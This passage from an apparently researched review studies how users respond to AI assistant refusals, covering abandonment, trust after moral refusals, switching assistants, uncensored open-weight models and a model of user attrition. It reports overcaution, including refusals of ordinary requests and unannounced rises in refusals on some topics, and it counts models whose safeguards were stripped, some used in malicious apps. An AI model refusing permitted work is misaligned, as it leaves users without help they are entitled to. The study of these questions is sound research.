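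Users were also more hostile after an apology, even when the reply wasn't a refusal. The newest models have almost stopped apologising when they refuse, and this result gives no reason to think that users miss the apologies.

Users also differ in how they react when an assistant says it can't do something. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed student conversations and found that ChatGPT stated a limitation in roughly 7% of the annotated turns. One student asked it to answer a job interview question in its own voice, and lost only two turns when it replied that it had no personal qualifications. Another asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book, learned that it couldn't see images, replied "dumbass" and left. The study concludes that a well-worded refusal can reduce engagement as much as a wrong answer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages expressing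 frustration were among the strongest signs that a ChatGPT user would soon stop, though it didn't look at refusals separately.

Neither Deshmukh nor Zeng counted how often users explained their purpose or changed the subject. Explaining is the sensible response for an honest user with a dual-use request, and it worked well for the simulated users in the study by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, but it is much less clear how many real users do this.

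### Why a closed conversation isn't a lost user

Stopping after a refusal is the hardest reaction to interpret. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched each story request with the earlier request it most resembled, 94% of the matches came from a different conversation. A researcher who studied one conversation at a time would think many of these people had given up, when they had started a new conversation.

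Companies can make the same mistake with their own data. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a creative assistant whose users appeared to abandon 59.5% of chats. The figure was too high because when users left a chat to export their work, the export was logged in a different session and the chat was counted as abandoned. Rewording was misleading too. Chat users reworded requests more often than people browsing a gallery, but mostly to adjust a result they had already received, for instance to make it bluer.

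*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations to study how they go wrong, but first removed those in which the model refused immediately and the conversation ended there.

*RAW* (2026), short for "refusal aversion in the wild", addresses the question more directly. It is designed to measure whether a refusal causes people to end a conversation. It covers 354,127 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in which a language model labelled 558,739 replies as refusals or not. The dataset also includes a numerical summary of each user's opening message, so researchers can compare conversations that began with similar requests. They need to do this because the request itself affects how a conversation goes, whether or not the model refuses.

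The effect of refusals on conversations doesn't show how many users leave the product, because someone who stops a conversation may return the next morning, and someone who continues may be arguing. Returning users can't be tracked reliably, since LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no user identifiers and the hashed IP addresses in WildChat don't reliably identify individuals. The refusal labels record only whether a refusal occurred, not whom it was meant to protect.

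### Trust after a refusal on moral grounds

Participants in *When Robots Say No* trusted a robot that simply obeyed far less than robots that refused, a comparison the robot experiments by Jackson and Mott did not include. Fifty-four people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, read ten scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, each with one of three responses chosen at random. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust at 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused out of concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused but offered a safer alternative.

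That is a huge difference, but morality may not explain it. A robot that lifts a crate that is too heavy for it is bad at its job as well as dangerous, and people might distrust it for either reason. Every order was risky, so no participant saw a robot refuse a harmless one, and neither refusing robot was curt. The scenarios also mix danger to the user with danger to others, and participants didn't rate how useful the robot was.

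A refusal that protects someone else could make an assistant seem more honest but less useful. An experiment can detect this only if it measures the two separately. Nahar and colleagues asked about both trust and usefulness, but they averaged all 13 items into one score because people who rated the system highly on one item tended to rate it highly on the others. If capability refusals had raised trust slightly and lowered usefulness by the same amount, the average wouldn't have changed.

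*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) measured moral trust separately from capacity trust, which is confidence that the adviser is able to do its job. Advisers who recommended action earned more moral trust than those who recommended inaction (4.4 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 7). Robots that recommended action also earned more capacity trust (5.2 against 3.9). However, these robots only gave advice and did not refuse any requests.

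Declining to do harm doesn't always make a machine look caring. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment by Zhang and Zhao with 447 people in China. After a long chat about stress, a chatbot gave its view on a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to save more people or rejecting harming anyone directly. Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot that accepted the harm, perhaps because they thought it cared about the people it would save. A user who sees a refusal as rigid rule-following may likewise see little kindness in the assistant.

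*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study in which 302 participants judged an AI more ethical when it upheld existing moral rules than when it made moral decisions itself. Participants in the rule-upholding group were also about twice as likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%). This suggests that "I don't give out home addresses" might earn more trust than "I don't think you should have his address", because it sounds like a rule for everyone rather than a judgement of the user.

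The advantage would disappear if users suspected that the rule served the company. One user told Tang and colleagues that blunt refusals send a "corporate" message. She was using ChatGPT for spiritual guidance and emotional support, so her experience may not apply to someone asking about a stranger.

None of these experiments separately measured participants' trust in an assistant's integrity and in its usefulness after it refused their own request in order to protect someone else. Such refusals could plausibly lead users to respect an assistant more and find it less useful, but this is untested.

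### Moving to another assistant

The same woman is the clearest case of switching in these studies. She was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT told her, "I can't break curses for you". After refusals like this, she turned to Gemini. It couldn't go as deep as she wanted, but she said "at least it could guide me somehow". It isn't clear whom ChatGPT's refusal was meant to protect, if anyone, and she was one of only six users Tang and colleagues interviewed.

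"Switching" can mean different things, even in a clear case like hers. Many people use several assistants, and moving one conversation to a competitor is a much smaller step than cancelling a subscription. A user might start asking another assistant for prayers, for example, but still bring tax questions to the first one.

Refusals also tend to coincide with other reasons to leave. A new model may refuse more than the old one while also costing more, running more slowly and writing worse. When Google's AI Studio counted blocked attempts towards a paid quota, each refusal also brought users closer to their usage limit, so someone who quit over this could have accurately cited either refusals or usage limits in a survey.

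The best way to separate these causes is to study a change in refusals when nothing else changes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds such changes. It regularly prompts models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records which requests they refuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, but the two models differ in many other ways, so a rise in use after GPT-5's release would be weak evidence that fewer refusals caused it.

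The unannounced changes are more useful. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion in early September. A company could compare people who often asked about one of these topics with similar people who didn't, before and after the change. If the first group's use fell more, the refusals would be the most likely cause, though a public controversy could also have changed their habits. Anthropic could run the same test in reverse on its August 2026 cut in biology blocks, checking whether use rose. Unlike the other refusals, those mainly protect other people. Only the companies have the usage data for these tests, although outsiders can find the dates of the changes.

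### Models without safeguards

Some people use models whose safeguards have been removed. This can be done with open-weight models because anyone can download and modify them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. It also counted 8,164 repackaged copies and 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such models. It classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious.

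The supply is large and programmers show a fair amount of interest, but these numbers don't measure how many people use the models or why. Three distributors made 52% of the copies, so much of the growth reflects the habits of a few very active uploaders, though some of them respond to requests. People also run models on their own computers to save money, keep their conversations private or satisfy their curiosity.

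The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Using a copy with the safeguards already removed takes less skill, but users still need a reason to switch to a model that is probably weaker than the one that refused them.

Zeng and colleagues found signs that people sort themselves between models. The share of opening messages that an automatic filter flagged as harassment or hate ranged from 0.2% to 7% depending on the model. Much of this difference came from repeated messages, but a large gap remained without them. Models with little or no safety training had the highest shares, while Claude 1 and a Llama 2 chat model had some of the lowest. Users who want what a cautious model refuses may therefore never appear in that model's logs, and its developer could conclude that refusals drive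 away hardly anyone. But the site sometimes assigned visitors a model and sometimes let them choose, and the data don't show which happened in each conversation.

When a user with bad intentions leaves for another tool, the refusal has protected the stranger only if that tool also refuses.

### How many users refusals could drive away

A small difference in how people react to one refusal can become a large difference over months of use. Suppose an assistant refuses a share r of requests, and each refusal makes a share q of the users who get it leave for good. After n requests, the share of users whom refusals have driven away is

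1 − (1 − r × q)ⁿ

As an illustration, if an assistant refuses 1% of requests and each refusal drives away 5% of the users who receive it, each request has a 0.05% chance of driving a user away. After 200 requests each, about 9.5% of users will have left (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). If each refusal drives away only 0.5%, about 1% will have left. None of these studies estimates the actual percentage of users a refusal drives away, either for refusals that protect third parties or for any other kind.

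The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same chance of a refusal, although biologists and security researchers get far more than most users. The table compares an even spread with one in which a tenth of users get all the refusals, at a rate of 10% of their requests, so that the overall rate is still 1%:

| Who gets the refusals | Users gone if each refusal drives away 5% | Users gone if each drives away 0.5% |
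|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| One user in ten | 6.3% (63% of that tenth) | 1.0% (9.5% of that tenth) |

If each refusal has a 5% chance of driving a user away, concentrating refusals on fewer people reduces the total loss but drives away nearly two thirds of those affected. A developer who tracked only the total might not notice that it had lost most of its biologists. Actual losses could be higher if users lose patience after several refusals, or lower if those who stay are the ones who mind refusals least.

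We can't tell from ratings of single answers which column is closer to the truth. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues gave unexplained refusals 1.2 out of 5, and that score is compatible with either 5% or 0.5% of them leaving. Asking people whether they would use a chatbot again, as Zheng and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring departures, but giving a low score is easier than leaving a familiar assistant.

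Measuring q directly would take a lot of users, because people leave for many other reasons. Suppose 10% of users stop using an assistant in a given month anyway, and a refusal raises this to a share p. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need the following number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + p × (1 − p)] ÷ (p − 0.10)²

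If a refusal raises the share to 15%, researchers need about 680 people who got a refusal and 680 who didn't. If it raises the share only to 10.5%, they need almost 58,000 in each group. A university could run the first study, but probably only a developer could run the second.

Even a developer couldn't run this experiment for every kind of refusal. It could correct a filter's mistakes for a random half of users and see whether more of them stay. But it can't give a random half of suspected stalkers the addresses they ask for, so for refusals that clearly protect someone, it can only compare different ways of refusing.
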